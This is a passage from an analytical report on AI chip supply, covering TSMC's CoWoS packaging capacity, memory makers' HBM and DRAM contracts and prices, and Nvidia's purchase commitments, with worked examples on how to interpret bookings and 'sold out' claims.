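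TSMC's packaging revenue provides a rough check on the unofficial capacity figures. Huang said that packaging provided about 8% of revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025, and he expected a share in the low teens for 2026. Total revenue was $122 billion in 2025, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company expects 44% growth in 2026. A packaging share of 12 or 13% would then mean packaging revenue of $21 to 23 billion, up about 70 to 90% from a little over $12 billion in 2025. The unofficial figures imply that average monthly capacity grew by about 80% in the same year. The match is only loose, because packaging revenue includes other products and depends on prices, but it makes it less likely that the unofficial figures are grossly exaggerated.

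A number that appears in several outlets is not necessarily better established. DIGITIMES published the 200,000 figure twice on the same day, in Chinese in *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026) and in English in Chen's article.

### Who gets the capacity

Morgan Stanley's estimates of CoWoS demand, in wafers a year, show Nvidia growing while its share shrinks:

| | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
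| Nvidia | 780,000 | 1,200,000 | +54% |
| All other customers | 604,000 | 1,482,000 | +145% |
| Total | 1,384,000 | 2,682,000 | +94% |
| Nvidia's share | 56% | 45% | |

A Morgan Stanley forecast from the summer of 2025 gives a rough idea of the other customers' shares for 2026. It put Broadcom at about 15%, AMD at 11% and Amazon's chips at 5%. Google's chips came to about 9%, but Broadcom's share already includes most of that, because Broadcom helps to design Google's chips and orders the packaging. Adding the two shares would therefore count most of Google's wafers twice. The forecast also put total demand for 2026 at about 1 million wafers, and the estimate for that year has since risen by almost 40%.

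*TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Morgan Stanley expected AMD to use more CoWoS in 2027 and Nvidia's share to fall. Nvidia's wafers still rise by more than half in the table above, and Morgan Stanley attributes AMD's gain to processors for AI agents, so the forecast doesn't support the conclusion that Nvidia's customers are leaving for AMD's accelerators. AMD makes both accelerators and server processors, and a wafer of server processors yields many more chips, each with much less AI computing power.

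The shift suggests that demand is spreading to more kinds of chip and more buyers. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, also reports an increase in advanced wafer capacity for Annapurna, Amazon's chip design unit, although Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced capacity.

During a shortage, a customer's share also depends on TSMC's decisions. TSMC told investors in April that it did not "play favorites". But in July Wei said it was working with customers to balance the supply of different processors, and DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reports that TSMC supplies AI accelerators first, so orders for server processors go elsewhere. A small allocation may mean that the customer wanted little or that TSMC gave it less than it wanted, and the wafer count alone doesn't show which.

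### Bookings, tools and buildings

Reports about CoWoS often mix customers' bookings with TSMC's equipment orders and its construction plans. These refer to different years, and different companies lose money if they prove wrong.

Customers' bookings for packaging indicate the demand they expect about a year ahead. If TSMC has space in a building, it can add capacity by buying tools, which take seven to nine months to arrive and then need installing and testing. A customer that wants more packaging in December 2027 therefore has little technical reason to commit before late 2026. It may book earlier to get ahead of rivals, which is why bookings are the figures most likely to be inflated.

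TSMC's pricing may lead customers to pad their orders further. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a possible rise of up to 20%, which TSMC had not confirmed. Wei said in July that he would not suddenly multiply prices by four or five, because his customers could not survive it. A supplier that holds its price down in a shortage has to ration by other means, which gives customers more reason to exaggerate their needs. A booking is better evidence of expected demand when the buyer also pays for the capacity. Wang (2026), in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints*, reports that both companies have invested in expanding their suppliers' substrate, packaging and testing capacity. Even these investments partly reflect competition between the two companies to secure supply.

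TSMC's equipment orders reflect expected demand somewhat further ahead, and TSMC pays for them. According to DIGITIMES, TSMC gave suppliers a much larger estimate than before early in 2026, covering its tool needs for all of 2027. By July the toolmakers were still waiting for the orders. The estimate resembles the soft orders that Terwiesch and colleagues studied, almost half of which the buyer, a chip manufacturer, later cancelled. Firm tool orders are stronger evidence because TSMC places them after assessing its customers' forecasts itself.

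New buildings and wafer fabs look furthest ahead. Wei said in April that a fab needs another one to two years after construction to reach full output, so one that TSMC starts in 2026 will mostly serve demand in 2029 to 2031. TSMC has several fabs for its 3-nanometer process, which many AI chips use, at different stages:

| 3-nanometer fab | Planned start of mass production |
| --- | --- |
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
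| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, further fab announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

TSMC had not usually added capacity to a process once it reached its target, so its decision to do so here is some evidence that it expects the demand to last. The company also plans 13 advanced wafer and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years.

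Announced investments are weaker evidence than fabs under construction. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. When analysts asked for a schedule, Wei said it would depend on the market and customers' demand. TSMC can slow such a plan if orders fall, but it cannot recover most of the money it has spent on tools.

TSMC's capital spending rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025. In January it planned to spend $52 to 56 billion in 2026. It pointed to the top of that range in April and raised the plan to $60 to 64 billion in July. Wei gave growing demand as the main reason for the increase and inflation in tool prices as the second. Because some of the added spending covers higher tool prices, capacity is growing more slowly than spending.

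In October TSMC raised its sales forecast but left its spending plan unchanged. We can infer little about its confidence from this, because sales in 2026 come from capacity it built earlier. TSMC said it was too early to give a spending figure for 2027. According to 张, the average analyst forecast was $75 billion, while Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. These figures are outsiders' predictions of TSMC's plans, though analysts sometimes quote them as a sign of demand.

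It is hard to tell how much of the spending goes to CoWoS because TSMC budgets for packaging as part of a group that includes testing and mask-making. The group gets 10 to 20% of the budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion in 2026. Wei said that the company moves money to whichever tools are holding up production, and that testers had also become scarce.

### How TSMC checks its customers' forecasts

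TSMC would lose a lot of money if it acted on inflated forecasts, so its decisions are useful evidence of how much of the demand is real. In January, Wei said he was "very nervous" about the spending plan and that a careless decision would be a disaster for the company. He had spent three or four months talking to TSMC's customers and their customers, mainly the cloud companies.

Wei said in July that he believed every customer told him the truth about its demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Suppose a cloud company plans to buy a million accelerators, and three chip designers each expect to win 60% of the order. Together they ask TSMC for capacity to make 1.8 million, which is 80% too high even though none of them has padded its order. TSMC can correct the error by asking the cloud company how many accelerators it plans to buy in all.

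The checks have become more physical over the year:

- In January Wei described asking cloud companies for evidence that AI was helping their businesses and looking at their finances. He also looked at the supply of power, turbines, server racks and cooling.
- In July he said that TSMC was checking the buildings, locations and racks of AI data centers, so that its chips would not end up in storage.
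- In October he said that TSMC had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply at US data centers, and that the results so far were good.

Site visits give TSMC good evidence against hoarding, because a customer that stockpiles chips has no data center to put them in. They are less useful for judging demand in later years. A building and a power connection can show that a customer will be able to use chips in 2027, but many of the sites that would need chips from a fab opening in 2029 do not exist yet.

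Another weakness of the interviews is that the cloud companies want TSMC to expand. They gain from plentiful chips, while TSMC bears most of the loss if its fabs stand idle. When Wei asked about electricity, one cloud company told him that it had planned its power supply five or six years earlier and that he should concentrate on TSMC's own bottleneck. That may be true, but it is also what a buyer short of chips would tell its supplier. Wei was satisfied that the cloud companies are "very rich", which means they can pay for the chips they order, but they may not keep ordering if AI services disappoint.

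After these checks, TSMC forecast in January that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow at an annual rate in the mid-to-high fifties percent from 2024 to 2029, or about nine- or tenfold in all. In July, Wei said the outlook was stronger but gave no new number. He expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 and was not sure whether it would dip along the way.

TSMC has not disclosed how far it discounts its customers' forecasts. When an analyst suggested in July that demand for its most advanced wafers was 30 to 50% above supply, Wei would only call the gap "very big". Any gap can include both requests that TSMC doesn't believe and demand that it believes but cannot yet meet, so subtracting TSMC's planned capacity from its customers' requests doesn't measure how much customers pad their requests.

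### When orders spill over

Customers that can't get enough CoWoS capacity can take their chips to another packager. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) describes demand moving to other chip manufacturers and to assembly and testing companies. Server processors are going to Amkor, ASE and ASE's subsidiary SPIL, which offer processes similar to CoWoS. Intel offers its own method, EMIB-T, particularly for custom chips from customers such as Google and Amazon.

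Some of this relieves the shortage. If ASE packages a server processor that would have used CoWoS, TSMC can use the freed wafers for accelerators. Wei welcomed Intel's method for a similar reason. TSMC earns most of its money from making chips and can sell more of them if another company packages them.

Spillover can also make demand look larger than it is if customers double-order, for example by reserving capacity at ASE while keeping their full booking at TSMC. Customers are less likely to double-order when the second supplier uses a different packaging method, such as EMIB-T instead of CoWoS, because adapting the package's design and testing it again takes engineering time.

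Double counting can occur even when nobody orders twice, because companies can divide the work on a single package. One company may make the interposer, another may attach the chips to it, and a third may mount the module on its substrate. If each reports its capacity for "CoWoS-like" packaging, adding the figures counts the same package up to three times.

Analysts can check packaging bookings against the supply of processor wafers. TSMC makes most leading AI chips, whoever packages them, and each processor chip can go into only one package. If bookings across all packaging suppliers require more processors than TSMC can make, some of those bookings are duplicates or will have to wait.

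## Reading memory contracts and prices

Most leading AI accelerators use HBM, and three companies make nearly all of it: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They also make most of the ordinary DRAM in servers, laptops and phones. In October 2025 SK hynix said its memory was virtually sold out through 2026. A year later, after prices had risen several-fold, it said its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029.

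Signed contracts cover only part of what SK hynix calls sold out. Prices have also risen partly because HBM uses so much factory capacity and because memory makers invested little before the boom. Sold-out claims and higher prices therefore do not by themselves show a sudden jump in what buyers expect from AI.

### How HBM is made

A memory maker starts with DRAM chips on a wafer, much as it would for laptop memory. It makes thousands of tiny vertical holes in each chip and fills them with metal so that signals can pass between layers. It then thins the chips, stacks eight or 12 of them on a base chip that communicates with the processor, and bonds the layers together. The finished stacks go to TSMC or another packaging company.

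A 12-layer stack of HBM4, the newest generation in mass production, holds 36 gigabytes (GB). Eight stacks give Nvidia's Rubin accelerator 288 GB, compared with 80 GB in the H100 of 2022. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm that tracks memory prices, expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, a 36 GB stack (288 gigabits) would cost about $860 to $1,580, and the eight stacks in one Rubin would cost about $6,900 to $12,700.

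A gigabyte of HBM uses more wafer area than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. The vertical connections and the circuits for HBM's wide data path occupy space that could have held memory cells. Stacking also wastes chips, because one faulty layer can ruin a whole stack. If 99% of layers are good, 92% of eight-layer stacks work, and 89% of 12-layer stacks do.

Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM needed about three times as many wafers as DDR5, the standard DRAM of current PCs and servers, for the same number of bits. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) estimates that HBM also costs about three times as much to make. Newer generations may be even more demanding. Samsung said in October 2026 that the chips in the next two, HBM4E and HBM5, are larger and need more metal wiring (권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*).

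### Why phones and PCs cost more

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers. Suppose memory makers produce 100 wafers, and each can hold three units of ordinary DRAM or one unit of HBM. If they use 20 wafers for HBM, they make 20 units of HBM and 240 of ordinary DRAM. If they move 10 more wafers to HBM, they gain 10 units of HBM and lose 30 of ordinary DRAM, a cut of 12.5%. Phone and PC makers then have to pay more, even if their own demand hasn't changed.

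In October 2025, SK hynix said that prioritizing HBM was constraining the supply of general-purpose memory, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) reports that cloud companies were also extending their data center plans from AI servers to general-purpose ones, and that their "aggressive additional orders" pushed up the price of conventional DRAM.

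Memory has become much more expensive for consumers. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that a 32 GB kit of DDR5 for a desktop PC cost about $675 in the US in late November 2026 and was still getting more expensive. Similar kits sold for around $100 in the middle of 2025. SK hynix expects shipments of PCs and phones to fall because memory is expensive and scarce.

So far, AI buyers have been able to grow partly by outbidding other buyers for memory, but those buyers' share of the supply is shrinking. The chairman of Adata, which assembles memory modules, said HBM and AI servers would use about 70% of DRAM capacity in 2027 (鲍, *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份*). If AI demand then grew by another 50% and memory makers added no capacity, it would need 105% of their output. AI's growth after 2027 therefore depends much more on new factories.

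### What "sold out" covers

A translated record of the call in 董 (2026), *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, shows that SK hynix's claim of October 2026 counts both memory that customers have signed for and memory they are still discussing. Long-term agreements (LTAs), which are multi-year supply contracts, account for more than 50% of the company's capacity in 2027 and 2028, but that figure does not extend to 2029. The company considers the volumes under discussion very likely to become purchases, because they rest on customers' specific plans.

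Suppose long-term agreements cover 55% of the company's capacity and the talks cover the other 45%. If all the discussed volume is bought, the company has sold everything. In the study by Terwiesch and colleagues, the chip manufacturer turned only 53% of soft orders into firm ones. At that rate, these customers would take 79% of capacity. The example shows how much the claim of being sold out depends on the talks, though the 53% rate is not a forecast for memory.

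박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*, reports that SK hynix wants to keep the share of its capacity under long-term agreements near the present level and adjust the rest to market conditions. "Sold out" therefore means that SK hynix expects to find buyers for everything it makes.

The October 2025 claim covered the next 14 months, and the October 2026 claim covers the next 38. The earlier claim held up well. Demand continued throughout 2026, and SK hynix's third-quarter revenue was more than four times that of a year before. This is weak support for the newer claim, which covers two more years and a period when new factories will open.

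Analysts can forecast a memory surplus even after suppliers have reportedly presold a year's output, as happened with NAND, the flash memory that stores data when the power is off. In August 2026, 鲍 relayed a DIGITIMES report that Samsung, Micron and SanDisk had presold their entire NAND output for 2027. In November, TrendForce forecast a NAND surplus for 2027. It expected contract prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter and the decline to spread to all products in the second, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*.

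### What the contracts commit buyers to

SK hynix had signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, including large cloud companies, by October 2026. They usually last five years, and some customers have asked for longer ones, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The price follows the market within an agreed range. Deposits and other safeguards are meant to ensure that customers' plans turn into orders.

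A price range protects each side from part of a market swing, but it also gives the buyer a reason to leave the contract if prices collapse. Suppose a cloud company agrees to buy memory in 2029 at $8 to $14 a unit and pays a deposit of $2 a unit. If the market price in 2029 is $4, honoring the contract costs the company at least $4 a unit more than buying elsewhere. If it could leave by giving up its deposit, it would save at least $2 a unit. A deposit makes an order firm only if the market price doesn't fall below the contract's minimum by more than the deposit.

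Micron's contracts are stronger because they are take-or-pay. According to 鲍's *美光电话会* (2026), Micron had signed 26 agreements by the end of September 2026, with about $150 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. Customers had backed the agreements with $32 billion, or about 21% of that amount, most of it in cash deposits. Memory prices have often fallen by more than that in a downturn. The strength of the contracts therefore depends largely on whether Micron would enforce the take-or-pay clause against its largest customers, and some memory contracts failed in earlier cycles.

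The $150 billion in contracts would cover only about seven months of sales at the $61.5 billion in revenue Micron expected for the following quarter, although some of the contracts run to 2031. Micron expects the agreements to provide more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. If revenue stayed at $61.5 billion a quarter for four years, 35% would be about $344 billion, more than twice the contracted amount. One likely reason for the gap is that the $150 billion counts only guaranteed minimum prices and quantities, and Micron can expect much more business from these customers than that.

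### The three makers compared

Samsung told investors in October 2026 that it had sold all its HBM for 2027 at its target prices and that major customers kept asking for more. It had signed LTAs with 10 large customers and was negotiating with 10 others. The companies' figures look similar but measure different things:

| | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term agreements | 14 customers | 10 customers, 10 more in talks | 26 agreements, including extensions |
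| Published coverage | LTAs for over 50% of 2027 and 2028 capacity | LTA target of 60–70% of 2030 capacity | Customer commitments for over 75% of 2027 output |
| HBM for 2027 | Volumes and prices agreed | Sold out | Mostly under contract |
| Expected shortage | Until 2030 | Through 2028 | No end in sight |

Micron's 75% is a share of one year's output and may include purchases outside its long-term agreements, so it doesn't show that Micron's customers are more committed than SK hynix's. Samsung's figure is a goal. The brokerage KB Securities estimated that buyers had booked 80% of Samsung's 2027 memory output (EconoTimes, *KB Securities Estimates Samsung Has Booked 80% of 2027 Memory Output*, 2026). The estimate combines five-year agreements for 70% of conventional DRAM and NAND with separate commitments for all of the HBM.

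The number of agreements is also a poor measure of demand for AI. Samsung said that phone, car and network equipment makers were now asking for LTAs too, and that existing customers wanted extensions well beyond what it had expected (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중*). A carmaker might sign for five years of memory because it expects AI companies to outbid it, without having any other view about AI.

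### Shells first, equipment later

Memory makers' investments show how far they trust these orders. SK hynix plans to construct its new fab buildings faster, but to open the cleanrooms in phases and install equipment as demand develops. Samsung has a similar plan, according to The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026). Micron expected to invest about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second, with most of the increase going to construction.

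A fab's building takes years to finish, but most of the fab's cost is equipment. By building early, a memory maker pays a modest amount for the option to expand quickly, and it can leave the cleanroom empty if customers change their plans. A company certain that it had sold three years of output would have less need for that option.

But the plan makes sense even for a maker that is confident about demand, because equipment arrives faster than a building goes up, and a machine bought too early may be obsolete by the time it is needed. If SK hynix fills the first shells with equipment as soon as they are ready, that will be strong evidence that it believes its customers' plans for the following years. If it leaves shells empty while still describing itself as sold out, that claim will deserve much less weight.

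### Requests for more than the makers can supply

SK hynix said in October 2026 that customers were asking for more than twice the HBM it could supply. A year earlier, it had said that a request from OpenAI came to more than twice global HBM capacity, measured in wafers. OpenAI made that request in connection with a letter of intent rather than a purchase. Such requests may include padding and duplicates, so neither ratio measures need.

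Customers' product designs are better evidence. Some customers want to replace 12-layer HBM4 with eight-layer HBM4E, and 董 mentions media reports that Nvidia is among them. A maker can build 100 stacks of 12 layers or 150 of eight from 1,200 DRAM chips, so the change lets customers build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory. Each stack will hold less, however. If an HBM4E chip holds 32 gigabits instead of 24, an eight-layer stack holds 32 GB, 11% less than a 12-layer HBM4 stack.

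SK hynix called the redesign a prime example of demand exceeding supply. That interpretation suits the company, but it is convincing because the customer is accepting a less capable product. A customer gives up much less by inflating an order in the hope of a larger share of supply. The redesign is therefore evidence of a real shortage in the next year or two, when these accelerators will ship.

For DRAM as a whole, 鲍's August report gives an industry estimate that makers could offer buyers only 60 to 70% of the buyers' original targets for 2027. Buyers therefore wanted about 1.4 to 1.7 times the available supply. The ratio doesn't show how much of that demand was real, but growth forecasts allow a rough comparison. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK hynix's parent group, expected memory demand to grow by 50 to 60% in 2027, while SK hynix expected buyers to get only about 25% more DRAM. If supply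 had met demand in 2026, buyers would then get about 80% of what they wanted in 2027.

The reported 60 to 70% is lower. Part of the difference must come from the shortage that already existed in 2026, and part may come from padded orders. Companies were certainly competing for shares of the supply. An industry source in the same report said that some did not know the makers were dividing up their 2027 output in July and August, and that those who knew kept quiet for fear of getting less.

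### Spot and contract prices

Memory has two main wholesale prices. Large buyers, such as cloud companies and phone makers, negotiate contract prices with memory manufacturers, usually for a month or a quarter at a time. Traders, module makers and smaller buyers pay spot prices for immediate delivery. The spot market handles a small part of total volume, so a few anxious buyers can move spot prices.

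Contract prices are the better guide to what large users need, because they apply to most of the memory that goes into products. Spot prices react faster to hoarding and rumors. If a chip's contract price is $10 and its spot price is $15, buyers without contracts are paying 50% more to avoid running out, and anyone with spare chips can profit by selling them or by waiting for a higher price. If the spot price then falls to $9, buyers have a reason to resist the next contract increase. When the spot price rises further above the contract price, it is a sign of panic. A drop below the contract price suggests that the shortage is easing, often before contract prices start to fall.

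Stock levels help distinguish hoarding from use, because a hoarding buyer's stocks should grow. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) mentions hoarding in November 2025 in connection with suppliers' low stocks, but it also describes falling inventories at PC makers, module makers and server manufacturers. The large American and Chinese cloud companies were using up their stocks quickly. The main buyers therefore seem to have been using the memory they received at that time.

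By July 2026, the spot and contract markets had diverged. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) describes thin spot trading in DDR4, an older memory standard, with buyers refusing to pay higher prices, just as server DRAM contract prices were about to rise sharply. Panic among small buyers is therefore a poor explanation for that summer's contract price increases. The comparison is imperfect because DDR4 goes mostly into older and cheaper products, while AI servers use newer memory.

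Long-term agreements are making spot and contract prices harder to interpret. Each agreement removes memory from the open market, so the spot price increasingly reflects the needs of buyers who couldn't get a contract. The price ranges in the agreements may also hold contract prices down. If many contracts have reached their ceilings, contract prices will rise more slowly even if the shortage is as bad as before.

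Reports from October 2026 fit that possibility. In *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, Han (2026) reports that price growth had slowed sharply while the makers continued to restrict shipments, and that industry sources expected supply to shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. That forecast plausibly applies to buyers without long-term agreements. It can't apply to the makers' total output, since SK hynix expected to ship about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third.

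### DRAM prices since 2025

The boom began from a weak market. DRAM revenue fell 5.5% to $27 billion in the first quarter of 2025 because contract prices were falling, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. By the fourth quarter, revenue had nearly doubled to $53.6 billion.

Forecasters underestimated how much memory prices would rise. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast for that quarter's increase in conventional DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23%, citing larger orders from cloud companies. Consumer DRAM prices rose by more than 20% in November, according to TrendForce's *Specialty DRAM Price Nov. 2025* (2025). Spot prices were still high in early December, with no sign of a correction.

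The table combines TrendForce's contract forecasts with SK hynix's average DRAM selling price. These measure slightly different things, because SK hynix's average includes HBM and changes with its product mix.

| Quarter | Change from previous quarter | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2025 | +18–23% | TrendForce forecast, October 2025 |
| Q2 2026 | Similar to Q3 | SK hynix's selling price |
| Q3 2026 | High twenties, in percent | SK hynix's selling price |
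| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | TrendForce forecast |
| Q1 2027 | +5–10% | TrendForce forecast, November 2026 |
| Q2 2027 | +3–8% | TrendForce forecast, November 2026 |
| Q3 and Q4 2027 | 0–5% each | TrendForce forecast, November 2026 |

SK hynix's results give a rough estimate of the total price rise. Its revenue grew by 328% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. If its volume grew by about 25%, in line with the DRAM market, its average memory price rose by a factor of about 3.4. Increases of about 28% in each of the last two quarters account for a factor of 1.6. On this estimate, prices roughly doubled in the two quarters before that, over the winter of 2025–26.

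Memory prices were rising more slowly by the end of 2026. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that makers of consumer electronics were struggling to absorb the cost. If TrendForce's forecasts for 2027 are correct, DRAM will still cost 8 to 31% more at the end of that year than at the end of 2026.

### Why HBM prices are catching up

HBM prices moved differently because customers usually agree on them well in advance. TrendForce reported that HBM3e cost more than four times as much as DDR5 in the second quarter of 2025. At the time, it expected HBM prices to fall in 2026 because the three makers were competing harder and buyers had healthy stocks. But ordinary DRAM became so expensive that by mid-2026 HBM was selling at close to the same price, TechInsights found.

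If HBM needs three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, and both sell at the same price per bit, a wafer of ordinary DRAM brings in three times as much revenue. Makers can then profit by moving wafers from HBM to ordinary DRAM, so accelerator designers have to pay much more for HBM to keep that capacity.

*HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) says HBM prices could more than double because of demand for Nvidia's Rubin, higher production costs and the spread of long-term agreements. Much of such an increase would only restore HBM's earlier premium over ordinary memory, so treating it as a second surge in AI demand would count the surge of 2025 and 2026 twice.

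### How long the shortage may last

Memory makers expect a long shortage. SK hynix expects it to last through 2030, according to Nam (2026), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. The company argues that more fabs no longer bring a proportional increase in supply because advanced production processes are becoming harder to introduce, new fabs take years to build, and HBM needs more resources per bit. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in September 2026 that he could not see when supply and demand would balance again, even after counting the industry's planned cleanrooms.

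These companies know their factories and customers better than outsiders do, but they also benefit when customers believe their forecasts of scarcity. A buyer who expects scarcity until 2030 is more likely to sign for five years and pay a deposit. Samsung's forecast of a tight market in 2028 is also not entirely independent, because the company based it partly on market research firms' views.

TrendForce, one of the best-known of those firms, became more cautious soon afterwards. On November 18, it forecast price increases of 0 to 5% in each of the last two quarters of 2027. A week later, it predicted flat contract prices for that half-year and cut its forecast for 2027 DRAM revenue to $1.153 trillion, still 69% more than in 2026, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Two days after that, it forecast that contract prices for all DRAM products would fall from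 the first quarter of 2028, as すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) reports. TrendForce expects growing supply to ease the shortage if server shipments grow more slowly.

The first cuts came early in the fourth quarter of 2026, when some Chinese cloud companies reduced their server DRAM orders for 2027, but only orders not covered by long-term agreements. North American cloud companies quickly took the memory they gave up. In NAND, the Chinese cuts were larger than the additional North American orders, and TrendForce began forecasting a surplus.

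This is a small test of how firm the order books are. The contracted volumes survived, while the uncontracted ones disappeared within weeks. SK hynix counts both kinds when it says it is sold out. Other buyers stepped in quickly for DRAM, which suggests there was real unmet demand behind the orders, at least for 2027. There was much less unmet demand for NAND.

Chinese companies cut their NAND orders partly because they were short of AI processors, without which much of the storage would sit unused, and partly because they already had large stocks. The cuts are therefore weak evidence about whether these companies have lost faith in AI. DoNews' *DRAM需求不确定性上升，2027下半年价格或转跌* (2026), a machine-written brief on TrendForce's later forecast, adds US politics, export controls and harder financing for neoclouds, the newer companies that mainly rent out AI computing. It also gives a pessimistic case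 in which DRAM prices start falling as early as the last quarter of 2027.

At the end of October 2026, Samsung's shares were 40% below their highest price of the previous year and SK hynix's were 53% below theirs, despite record profits. The Korea Daily links this to investors' worries about the cost of AI investment and about new capacity, including that of Chinese memory makers.

### How past restraint raises prices

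Memory prices can rise steeply even if expectations about AI haven't changed. Fabs take so long to build that decisions made in 2023 and 2024 largely determined memory makers' production capacity in 2026. The makers lost money in the 2023 glut and cut investment, and prices were still falling in early 2025.

Suppose that everyone expects demand to grow by 25% a year and it does, but the makers, cautious after their losses, add only 15% to capacity. The price has to rise until buyers give up the difference:

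price after one year ÷ price before = (demand growth ÷ supply growth)^(1/ε)

Growth here is a ratio, such as 1.25 for 25%, and ε is the price elasticity, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Memory buyers have few substitutes, so ε is probably small. If demand grows by 25% a year and supply by 15%, an elasticity of 0.2 means the price rises in the first year by a factor of (1.25 ÷ 1.15)^5, or 1.52. After two such years the price is 2.3 times its starting level, even though demand grew exactly as everyone expected. With an elasticity of 0.5, the first-year increase is only 18%.

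Expectations also changed. SK hynix said in October 2026 that demand had grown far beyond initial forecasts, and TrendForce's sudden revision a year earlier suggests the same. Prices show that demand in 2026 was higher than memory makers had prepared for two or three years earlier. They can't show how much of the increase came from buyers' optimism and how much from makers' caution, and they contain almost no information about demand in 2029.

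Memory makers remain somewhat cautious about investing. Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, more than the 76.8 trillion it planned to invest in the whole year. SK hynix planned to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, though it also expected to invest much more in 2027. Builders and toolmakers can only work so fast, which also limits investment. Samsung said that extra investment in 2027 would add little to its output in 2028.

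### Memory prices inside investment budgets

Expensive memory also inflates the figures that analysts use to measure AI investment. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast in August that the capital spending of major cloud companies would grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and that DRAM and NAND would make up 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Setting total spending in 2025 at 100 gives:

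| | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total capital spending | 198 | 297 | +50% |
| Memory | 93 | 202 | +117% |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 | −9% |

On these figures, memory would account for more than the entire increase in spending in 2027, so cloud companies would spend less than before on everything else, including buildings and processors. TrendForce has since lowered its memory forecasts, so 68% is probably too high. The calculation still shows how a budget can grow by half without a matching increase in computing power.

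The lower forecast from November has the same problem on a smaller scale. If DRAM revenue grows by 69% in 2027 and volume by about 25%, the average price has to rise by 35%, so price accounts for more of the revenue growth than volume does. Purchase commitments that include memory, such as Nvidia's, also need to be corrected for price increases before they can be used to measure how much hardware a company expects to use.

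## Reading a chip company's purchase commitments

Nvidia designs AI chips but has no chip factories, so it must reserve wafers, packaging and memory from suppliers such as TSMC and SK hynix. Purchase commitments are the amounts a company has contracted to pay its suppliers in the future. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $390 billion a year later. These figures come from Nvidia as the buyer, while most figures on AI hardware orders come from sellers or outside analysts.

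### Where to find the figures

An order usually stays off the buyer's balance sheet until the goods arrive. Companies listed in the US describe large outstanding orders in the notes to their quarterly report (Form 10-Q) and annual report (Form 10-K), usually under the title "Commitments and Contingencies". These reports are free on the Securities and Exchange Commission's website. Nvidia (2026) reports its commitments as of the end of July in Note 10 of its quarterly report, with a table of payments by year.

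Only one row of that table, "supply and capacity", covers parts and production for the products Nvidia sells, and it came to $279 billion in July. The note's other rows and tables cover rented cloud computing, leases, investments in other companies, and guarantees for customers, and bring the total to about $530 billion. Headlines sometimes use this kind of total. For example, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports $540 billion of combined commitments to suppliers and customers in October.

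The years in the table are fiscal years. Nvidia's fiscal 2028 runs from February 2027 to January 2028, so it is almost the same as calendar 2027.

### A year of growth

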